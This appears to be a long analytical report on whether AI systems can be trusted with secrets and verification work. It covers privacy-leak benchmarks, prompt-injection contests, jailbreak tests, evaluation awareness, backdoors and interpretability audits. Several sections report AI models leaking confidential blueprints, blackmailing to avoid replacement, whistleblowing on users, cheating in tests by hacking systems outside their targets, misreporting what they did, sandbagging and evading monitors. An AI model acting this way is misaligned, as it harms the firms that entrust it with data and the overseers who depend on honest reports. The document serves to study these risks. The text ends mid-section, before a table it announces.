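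Human inspectors could start sooner than an AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could count chips and look for unexplained cables, but they would find it much harder to establish what the chips were computing without seeing the host's secrets. The paper also cites an earlier assessment that the most demanding audits, which include destroying sample chips to test them and watching continuously for deception, are not yet feasible.

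### Would suspicious states agree?

One political objection is that states that need such a system would distrust each other too much to accept it. They would have to let a rival install equipment in their most valuable data centres and send guards to watch it. Russia has suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear treaty with the United States, and opposes intrusive inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*. The Star reported that China has resisted nuclear talks with the United States, partly because it distrusts older verification methods.

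The opposite view has some historical support. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible, when the United States and the Soviet Union still had many reasons to distrust each other. Better verification can make an agreement acceptable to states that would otherwise refuse it. But people can count missiles and watch them being destroyed. Accepting a computer's verdict about another computer requires more trust, particularly if the other side helped build the one doing the inspecting.

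The Federation of American Scientists proposes monitoring nuclear weapons with satellites and other remote sensing instead of inspectors on the ground. Satellites can show that a missile silo exists or that a data centre has doubled in size, but not which AI model is running in the data centre. If states refused on-site inspection, remote sensing would therefore be a much weaker substitute in an AI treaty than in a nuclear one.

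## How well do current models keep the secrets they are given?

A company can't limit an email assistant to answering "yes" or "no", so it has to rely partly on the model's discretion. Researchers have tested that discretion in simulated offices, public hacking contests and staged dilemmas. Over the past year, the best models have become much harder for outsiders to trick. It is less clear whether they have improved at the ordinary tact people expect of a good secretary.

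### Knowing who may know what

A patient who tells her doctor that she has epilepsy would expect the doctor to mention it to a specialist, but not to a loan officer at her bank. *Loose Lips* (2026) uses a similar example to explain contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. According to the theory, passing on information violates privacy only if doing so breaks the norms of the setting in which the information was shared.

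*PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists five things that determine whether information may be shared: the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any one of them can change the answer. For example, a personnel department may send an employee's diagnosis to the company doctor, but not to a client unless the employee has agreed.

This makes it hard to protect secrets with a simple filter. A filter that blocked names and medical terms would stop the doctor's letter to the specialist, but might pass a note telling a client "he's at the hospital again on Friday". The model has to work out who everyone is and what each person is allowed to know, often from documents that don't include this information.

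Researchers test how well a model keeps secrets by giving it some facts that a task requires and others that the recipient shouldn't learn. They have to count the required facts it omits as well as the secrets it leaks, because a model could avoid every leak by writing nothing.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025), an early test of this kind, studied agents that carry out tasks on websites. The agents, built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude, were supposed to use sensitive information only where the task needed it, but they were prone to using more. Changing the prompt reduced the leaks. Watching the agents complete whole tasks gave a more realistic measure than asking the models about privacy, because a model may be able to state a rule and still break it while doing a task.

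CIMemories, which Mireshghallah and colleagues built later in 2025, tests assistants that remember earlier conversations. As *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes it, the assistant's memory holds a detailed profile of each invented user. The test pairs each profile with tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord, and labels whether each fact belongs in each task. Medical history, for example, doesn't belong in a loan application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models of the time broke these rules for up to 69% of the facts.

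*CI-Work* (2026) tested models as agents in 125 workplace scenarios. The researchers wrote 25 and used Gemini 3 Pro to help produce the other 100. In each one, the agent looks up four facts that a recipient needs and four that the recipient shouldn't get, then has to pass on only the first four. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3.

Keeping secrets is difficult partly because one message can involve several of them. If a model withheld each secret 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would reveal at least one secret in about 34% of messages involving four.

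GPT-5.2 both generated the CI-Work test material and marked the answers, which is a weakness in the figures. The marks depend on what one model classes as sensitive, and offices differ a lot about this. Some firms publish everyone's salary internally, while others would dismiss an employee for revealing one.

The results also provide little evidence about whether more capable models are more discreet. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3 came out within weeks of each other in early 2025, and one had three times the violation rate of the other, so a developer's choices in training probably matter at least as much as general ability. Both models are now old, and their successors may do considerably better. Even this group of models showed some sign of social understanding, since they were more cautious in some kinds of exchange than in others.

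### Leaks that a text check would miss

An agent can reveal a secret through its actions alone. Suppose a user has told her shopping assistant that she is pregnant, and asks it to buy a birthday present for a friend. If the assistant browses maternity clothes along the way, the shop can guess from the clicks that she is pregnant. SPILLage, a 2026 study that *PrivacyFlow* summarises, ran web agents on live shopping sites and found that they overshared through actions such as clicks and navigation five times as often as through text, so a monitor that reads only an agent's messages would miss most of the oversharing.

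Customising a model can also make it less discreet. *Privacy Collapse* reports that models trained further to be more helpful can start to reveal private details where nobody needs them, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. The training material was harmless and had no obvious connection with secrecy. This weakens one of the main arguments for trusting an AI, that the copy doing the job is identical to the copy that passed the tests. A company that tests a model and then trains it on its own sales emails has to test it again.

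The simplest remedy is to show the model less. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* observes that most approaches store memories as one flat list and leave the model to work out which are relevant. It proposes grouping them by area of life. A designer could go further and load only the housing group when the user writes to a landlord, so that the model wouldn't see the user's diagnosis and couldn't mention it. This works less well when a task needs information from more than one group, such as when a tenant wants the landlord to know that they need a ground-floor flat because of an illness.

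Most of these tests also stop after one task, even when the agent works on a live website. A real assistant might write to the same client for months, revealing a little each time. *Loose Lips* extends CIMemories to conversations in which one agent's private information can leak over several turns, which is closer to how people accidentally reveal things.

### Contests to trick AI agents

Outside attackers put the model under more pressure than an awkward email does. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents through prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported how often such attacks worked in an earlier contest and how easily they carried over from one model to another.

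*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results, which come from a three-week contest. Competing for a share of $40,000, 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary job, such as sorting email or reviewing code, and let the attacker control one piece of text that the agent would read while doing it. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave its user no sign of it.

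In one scenario, an assistant checking for urgent messages marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, and the user suspects nothing. The scenarios covered many kinds of harm, so the results don't measure the theft of secrets alone. But an agent that will hide an email on a stranger's orders might well forward one too. If the owner of a secret doesn't know it was stolen, they can't limit the damage.

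The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Their success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Opus 4.5 still failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios used in the main rounds. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so the attackers didn't seem to be running out of ideas.

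Dziemian and colleagues gave the attackers some unrealistic advantages. The attackers could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action would count as a success, whereas a real thief would have to guess at both. But each attacker had only one turn, while a real thief could read the assistant's reply and write again.

More capable models resisted attacks slightly better on the whole, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the success rate of attacks on a model and the model's score on a set of hard science questions was −0.31. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks worked on one of them nearly twice as often as on the other. Within the Claude family, though, attacks succeeded less often on the larger models,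 with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. A company choosing a model for sensitive work would learn more from who trained it, and how, than from its general ability.

Attacks also transferred between models. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, and only 2.5% of them worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on the worst model, Qwen3 VL 235B. But the 44 of these attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. An attack that beats the best-defended model may therefore beat most of the others. A single generation made a large difference for Gemini. The re-run attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

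Gray Swan has continued the contests, with rounds up to August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has also begun a three-week contest, with large prizes, in which contestants attack agents as companies deploy them, which should give a better idea of the danger to real users.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

Attackers can usually try many times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from another Gray Swan test, which used very strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would succeed at least once 38% of the time after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. The gap at a hundred attempts suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some situations and keep failing in others, however often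 the attacker tries. Owners therefore need to know which kind of situation their own assistant is in, which an average doesn't show.

Figures that VentureBeat took from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report published with the model) show how large these differences can be. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, an attacker given 200 attempts was more likely than not to succeed at least once, even with safeguards.

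| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, general Gray Swan test | – | 5.5% after 15 |
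| Claude Opus 5, general Gray Swan test | – | 2.0% after 15 |

The tests differ, so the rows don't form a single trend. The last two rows are comparable, and both come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model used a web browser with Anthropic's own software. This is a large improvement on the figures from early 2026, but the testers picked the scenarios, and a thief would look for one they hadn't thought of.

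Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But among the models Anthropic compared, it refused malicious requests least often when working as an agent, in tests without the extra safeguards that the company applies to its products. A model that resists a stranger's hidden instructions therefore won't necessarily resist a user with bad intentions, such as a dishonest employee who is allowed to use their employer's assistant and can make requests directly.

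*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of attempts hidden in outside material, so about one in 35 of the hidden attempts succeeded. A single score doesn't show how quickly the risk grows when an attacker keeps trying.

Developers differ widely in how much they publish about prompt injection. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 in four settings and reported the effect of repeated attempts in three tests. OpenAI published one score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks in one setting, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Many of the alarming numbers above concern Claude because Anthropic publishes the most, and the contest results suggest that rival models were weaker. Designs that keep outsiders' text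 away from an agent's controls would reduce the risk for any of these models, but would make the agent somewhat less useful.

### Knowledge that a chatbot should withhold from everyone

Developers also train chatbots to withhold some information from all users, such as how to carry out a terrorist attack. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for the US Congress, covertly tested this on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, all four produced feasible information for an attack in under 12 hours. The investigators checked the information through their own research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

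The safeguards detected the requests and in every case refused, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got round them with common techniques. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train a model on a secret and then train it not to reveal it. The model would store the secret the same way it stores dangerous knowledge, and the same kinds of safeguards would have to protect it.

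ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators assigned each chatbot at random to one of two types of attack and ran the test once. They didn't reveal which chatbot produced which plan, so readers can't rank the four companies. The test was also too small to show how often the safeguards fail, but they failed in all four attempts, which makes it hard to argue that failure is rare.

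The comparison with secrets also has limits. The GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, and that the chatbots had mainly saved time by combining it into a plan. A secret fact would be harder to extract if the attacker didn't know the model had it. The companies told the GAO they had several layers of protection and had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

### Giving secrets away on purpose

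In the cases so far, the model made a mistake or an outsider manipulated it. A model might also disclose a secret because doing so serves a goal it is pursuing. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study, tested this on 16 leading models from several developers. The researchers placed each model in a fictional company, gave it a harmless business goal, and let it read sensitive information and send emails without asking anyone.

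In an experiment on corporate espionage, a competitor asked the model for confidential defence blueprints. The company's plans conflicted with the goal it had given the model, but nobody threatened to replace the model, and it had a guarantee that it would stay in use. According to a summary by Sluijs, all 16 models handed over the blueprints at least some of the time, because this would serve the original goal.

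In other experiments, models that faced replacement tried to blackmail an employee. Blackmail abuses a secret without necessarily revealing it. Sluijs reports that most models still attempted blackmail when they learned that their replacement would have identical goals.

Critics object that these situations were contrived. The researchers gave the model a goal, made the company abandon that goal, and then had a competitor ask for the document that would help achieve it. These events rarely coincide in a real office, and an employee who received such an email would probably ask a manager about it. A model may also have responded as if the scenario were a story in which the blueprints were meant to be leaked, or detected that it was in a test.

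The researchers reply that they meant the experiments as stress tests, to find dangerous behaviour before it did real harm. In their announcement, as reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), they said they knew of no such case in actual use. The experiments are poor evidence of how often a model would betray an ordinary employer, but the behaviour appeared in models from every developer tested, so one company's careless training can't explain it. Someone determined to get the blueprints could also create such a situation deliberately.

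Later models do better on broader tests of conduct. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 scored better than its predecessors on an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that Opus 5.5 did better still, and that it is much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits people set for it or to take actions that are hard to reverse. Sending blueprints to a competitor would exceed those limits and be hard to reverse. The new tests include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, which partly answers the complaint that such tests are contrived. But an overall score can improve while one kind of failure persists, so a company with blueprints to protect would want to know how often the model leaks secrets.

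### When the model reports its user

A model can also disclose a secret for reasons that many people would admire. In May 2025, Anthropic described tests in which Claude Opus 4 found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When the model had command-line access and was told to take initiative, it sometimes locked users out of their systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement.

Later that year, Agrawal and colleagues studied whistleblowing across several model families in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* The rate varied widely between families. It rose when the prompt encouraged the agent to act morally, and fell when the agent had a more complex task or more obvious alternatives to reporting. A company could therefore make its secrets less safe, perhaps without realising it, by adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions that encourages it to act morally.

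A firm that shows its accounts to an AI model doesn't expect the model to report a suspected crime to a newspaper, so the firm would see such a report as a failure even if the model were right. If the model has misunderstood, the firm can't take the information back. A payment that looks like a bribe may be a legal settlement, and the document that explains it may be in a folder the model can't open.

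Even a very accurate model would make many false accusations, because most companies aren't committing serious fraud. Suppose 100 companies in 100,000 are, and a model recognises 99% of the guilty and wrongly accuses 1% of the innocent. It would report 99 guilty companies and 999 innocent ones, so about ten out of every eleven reports would be false. Honest companies that learned this would have good reason to keep their records away from the model. An outsider who wanted a rival's secrets exposed would also have a reason to make the rival look guilty.

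There is still a serious case for allowing some disclosure. Society doesn't let human professionals keep every secret. In many countries, doctors must report certain infectious diseases and banks must report suspicious payments. A fraud that once needed the silence of a dozen clerks, any of whom could have gone to the police, might need only one AI system. If models never report anything, replacing staff with AI would remove a safeguard that the public has relied on without much thought.

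Much of the conflict disappears if everyone knows the exceptions in advance. Under contextual integrity, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends partly on the terms on which the information was shared, so a patient whose doctor reports a case of tuberculosis hasn't suffered the same wrong as one whose doctor gossips. Two merging companies could agree that their AI intermediary will report evidence of fraud to a named lawyer, who would investigate before anyone else was told. The model could also stop work and tell the user why, which protects the secret without assisting a possible crime.

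Neither measure would do much about users who are the criminals. These users would ignore the model's objections and, if they could, choose a model that reports nothing. A duty to report would therefore have to come from the law or from an agreement among developers, and it would still be hard to enforce on models that anyone can download and retrain.

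## Can testing show that a highly capable model is trustworthy?

Before two companies let a model judge their merger, they can test it on ten thousand mock mergers. Even if it never leaks a figure or favours either side, the companies still have to infer how it will behave when the books are real and billions depend on the verdict. That inference is less safe for a capable model than for a lift cable, which holds the same load whether or not anyone is watching. The model may recognise the test and behave better than usual, or it may pass in a way the testers never intended. Someone may also have planted a fault in it that ordinary testing won't trigger.

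### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records resembling real use. A clue can be as simple as a file's size. *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), from Apollo Research, describes a scenario in which models checked a file that supposedly held a model's weights, found it far too small, and concluded that the scenario was implausible.

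Some simple algebra shows how much this matters. Let *u* be how often a model misbehaves when it believes it is in a test, and *v* how often it misbehaves when it believes the situation is real. Let *a* be the share of tests that it takes for tests, and *b* the share of real situations that it mistakes for tests. Then

measured rate = *a* × *u* + (1 − *a*) × *v*

real rate = *b* × *u* + (1 − *b*) × *v*

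real rate − measured rate = (*a* − *b*) × (*v* − *u*).

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real situations for tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%, but the rate in real use will be 9%. The gap disappears if the model can't distinguish tests from real work, or if it behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic asks Claude for this consistent behaviour in its published principles, which allow Claude to point out that it may be in a test but advise it to act as if the consequences may be real.

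Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic looks for this awareness with interpretability tools, which read the numbers a model computes internally, and counts a transcript only if the awareness seems to have affected what the model did. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the share of transcripts counted was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. In June 2025, Apollo had found models acting on a stated suspicion of a test in less than 1% of cases. These measures differ too much to show a precise trend, but evaluators have already had to discard results. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set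 of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because the model had recognised the tests so often (Willison, 2025). An outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on another leading model for the same reason.

A high rate of test awareness is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless, so researchers have tried changing the awareness to see whether behavior changes too. In one method, called steering, they find the pattern of internal activity that goes with "this is a test" and suppress it while the model works. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that doing this to Claude Mythos Preview made the model cooperate more with people trying to misuse it but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic's results for its next release, Opus 4.7, were more worrying because suppressing the awareness made that model more deceptive.

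A simpler method is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this by adding one sentence to a task that offered an easy way to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the sentence and 53% with it. Its successor, Fable 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without it and 7% with it. The author calls the findings very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work and this comparison used a single environment. The 34% may also underestimate *v*, because the model could have suspected a test in some of the runs without the sentence.

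The same author had at first found Fable 5.2 almost unbelievably honest, with hardly any cheating in most of a larger set of tests. Some of the cheating that the automated grader reported looked like a grader error because the model's account of its work was so plausible. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code. Two companies that relied on the model's own summaries would have made the same mistake.

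Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. In Anthropic's steering experiments on Mythos Preview, the conditions with more awareness generally had more misbehaviour. A model convinced that nothing is real may see no reason to be careful. In that case *v* − *u* is negative and tests exaggerate the danger, but such a model could still do real harm if it mistook a real merger for an exercise.

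Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is harder for secrets, because the most realistic test of whether a model will keep a secret uses a real one, which is exposed if the model fails. Documents from an old merger would be safer, but the outcome may be in the model's training data.

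### Passing the wrong way

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models sometimes broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. The model may hack only certain targets and must follow the test's other rules. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reported how often models broke these rules. The institute used another AI model to read the full record of each run and mark any action that wasn't allowed. It had tuned this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had found.

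Every model sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked computers that weren't targets or probed the testing software for the answer. The rates are minimum estimates, since the monitor may have missed some attempts. In the starkest case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to break into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

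When the researchers asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models didn't consistently admit to the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide either. Often it didn't mention the cheating, and in other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. A company that suspects a leak therefore can't rely on the model's answers to find out whether one happened.

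Cheating at a hacking puzzle is different from betraying a client, because a model told to break into things may reasonably treat a shortcut as part of the game, as many human contestants would. But a model that oversteps its authority in order to finish a task could expose a secret without meaning any harm. For example, an AI evaluating a confidential merger might ignore an instruction to work offline and search for both companies' names together, which would reveal to the search provider that a deal was under way.

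In 9 of 43 AISI test runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. A company using the ordinary product would face a lower risk. Still, the incident shows that making a test more realistic can make it more dangerous.

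Models have also obtained secret test answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model was supposed to find obscure facts on the web, but worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Developers can train models to stop cheating in ways they know about. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task stays within its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

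### Are more capable models less trustworthy?

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what developers or users want. In some tests, the model receives a goal and a strong instruction to pursue it at all costs. In others, it receives a goal without that instruction. One test gives the model no goal and checks whether it will deliberately do badly (sandbagging) to avoid having some of its abilities removed.

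In June 2025, Apollo found that more capable models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI schemed more on average. But the results varied a lot by task, and in several cases a more capable model schemed significantly less than an older one on some tasks and significantly more on others. Training also changed how much a single model schemed. Apollo had advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. The released version schemed about half as often when it wasn't under pressure to achieve its goal, and showed no measurable scheming on four of the tests. Under pressure, the two versions didn't differ significantly overall.

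Apollo acknowledges that its scores are hard to interpret. If one model schemes in 70% of runs and another in 30%, the first may be better at spotting the opportunity or more willing to take it. The difference matters when choosing a model to hold secrets, because a low score from a model that couldn't think of a way to cheat is no reason to expect a more capable successor to be honest. The score is much better evidence if the model saw the opportunity and declined it.

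AISI's newer study found no clear relationship between capability and attempts to cheat. Along with Apollo's mixed results, this makes it hard to argue that models inevitably become less trustworthy as they become more capable. But a more capable model is harder to catch if it misbehaves. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests without being noticed, it succeeded, and it sometimes also evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Both companies had told the models to hide something, so these results are little evidence of how willing the models are to do so. Still, a clean result on the next model will be weaker evidence of trustworthiness than the same result on the last one.

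### Faults that no test can find

Somebody could also design a model to pass every test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a model can give it a back door, a hidden fault that no efficient test of its behaviour will reveal.

The simplest version uses a digital signature, the same tool that secures an attestation. Suppose a dishonest developer sells the merging companies a model that judges which of them is riskier. The developer builds in a small extra calculation, which treats certain digits in the accounts as a message *m* and others as a signature *s* on that message. With *vk* as the public key for checking signatures,

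verdict = the attacker's choice, if Verify(*vk*, *m*, *s*) = true

verdict = the honest answer, otherwise.

Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. The attacker has the key, so they can adjust a few unimportant digits, such as the pence in a long list of expenses, to form a signature and get any verdict they like. The companies don't have the key, so they could run a billion mock mergers a second for a century and practically never hit a valid signature, and every answer they saw would be honest.

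The proof assumes that unforgeable digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. The weaknesses AI companies disclosed in December 2026 don't help testers, because an attacker can choose a signature scheme without those weaknesses.

Somebody who could inspect the model might notice the extra calculation, so Goldwasser and colleagues built a second kind of back door that stays hidden even from an expert who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers used at the start of training. The proof that it stays hidden rests on a stronger assumption, that a certain mathematical problem related to lattices is hard. It covers only some simple kinds of network, so it doesn't show that anybody could hide a back door this well in a large language model. Draguns and colleagues came closer to showing that in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language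 Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). They built a cryptographic check into the type of network that language models use, designed so that even someone with the full weights couldn't feasibly work out how to trigger the back door.

One response is to disable back doors without finding them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and another group of colleagues showed how to do this when the correct answers follow a simple enough mathematical pattern. If the function *f* that the model is meant to compute is linear, for example, then for any random number *r*,

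*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

The user asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, both of which look random, and subtracts one answer from the other. The model never receives *x* itself, and adding *r* scrambles any trigger that the attacker hid in it. But nobody knows a formula like this for judging whether a merger is risky. The companies could do something similar by rounding all the figures and having another model reword the documents. That would destroy a trigger made of exact digits or phrases, but not one that depended on meaning, such as a mention of a particular port in a particular year.

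These results show only what an attacker who controls the training could do. A well-known developer with no stake in the merger has little reason to rig the model's verdict, but a state that supplies the inspector for an arms treaty has much more to gain from doing so. Limits on the model's output wouldn't prevent a rigged verdict.

### Looking inside

If behaviour can mislead, testers might do better by examining the model's internals. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested this by training models to use information while denying they had it. One set of models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never wrote it. Another followed instructions hidden in a simple code, such as to reply only in capital letters, and refused to reveal them. The last set answered as if the user were a woman (or, in other versions, a man),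 but denied knowing the user's gender.

A smaller AI model then served as the auditor and tried to guess the secret. In some trials it had only the tested model's replies. In others it also had information from inside the tested model, such as the words that model seemed to be considering halfway through its calculations. The researchers compared this approach with several ways of getting the secret out through conversation.

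The best methods needed no access to the model's internals. In the most direct one, the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and let the model finish it. This and a similar method revealed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They mostly failed on the secret word, though asking for it in another language helped. Methods that examined the model's internals also improved the auditor's guesses about the instruction and the gender, but by less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret internally, which leaves these methods nothing to detect.

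These results are a problem for anyone who wants a model that is both open to inspection and good at keeping secrets. If an auditor can extract a hidden fact by writing the first words of the model's response, a thief with the same access can too. An operator can restrict that access to auditors, but then keeping the secret depends on the operator's controls as well as on the model.

The experiment was also easier than a real audit. The auditor knew that there was a secret and what kind it was, and when the secret was the user's gender, a guess would be right half the time. In an earlier draft, the researchers had trained two of the sets of models on little besides the secret, which made the internal tools work unrealistically well on the secret word. They fixed this by mixing in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation. A secret that a model picked up gradually over a long period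 of training might be harder still to find.

### Blind audits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in its training would reward, even when users wouldn't want it, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data identified it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

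A later Anthropic experiment, described by Live in the Future, used an AI auditor on a model with similar quirks, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The auditor had to identify the motive behind dozens of these habits. It succeeded less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools and 12–15% of the time with a new one, the natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity into sentences. Even with the new tool, the auditor missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts, although the model was behaving very oddly.

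Human teams with the training data did far better, but an outside client will rarely get that data. The two merging companies would probably be in the same position as the team that failed. They could hire an auditor to work on the developer's premises, but the auditor would depend on the developer to hand over everything relevant.

AI auditors might also be too lenient with models from their own family. Anthropic tested whether Claude models score transcripts higher when told that Claude wrote them. *Section 4b*, another summary of the Mythos Preview findings, reports that the effect was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for the older Haiku 4.5. This suggests that the bias is small in the two newer models, but two models with the same training could still overlook the same problem.

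### What interpretability has contributed to release decisions

Anthropic now uses these tools in its pre-release assessments, and they have produced results that behavioural tests couldn't. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This finding is more useful than a count of bad actions to a company deciding whether to give the model its secrets. Clearer instructions may be all a model needs if it misunderstands a rule, but they are less likely to help if it understands the rule and breaks it.

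Finding a problem is easier than showing that there isn't one. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged it very unlikely that its models had severe, widespread misalignment that it didn't know about. It based this partly on its alignment assessment, and partly on its experience with earlier models and how it had trained the new ones. It also listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If the tools for detecting this awareness miss some of it, Anthropic's correction for it will be too small.

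In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. In September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The June assessment had correctly warned that Mythos 5 could be reckless, but only an unusually realistic test, with a live internet connection, showed that this recklessness could affect real people.

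### When the audit finds nothing

In most of these exercises, the auditors knew there was something to find, whereas a real auditor doesn't know and has to decide when to stop looking. Taylor and colleagues at AISI tested this situation more directly in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. The second team couldn't reliably distinguish these models from the others.

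How much a clean audit should reassure people depends on how many hidden aims the audit would have caught. Let *h* be the chance, before the audit, that a model hides a dangerous aim, and *c* the chance that the audit would catch it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model still hides something after a clean result is

*h* × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *h* × *c*).

The table shows the result if one model in a hundred has such an aim.

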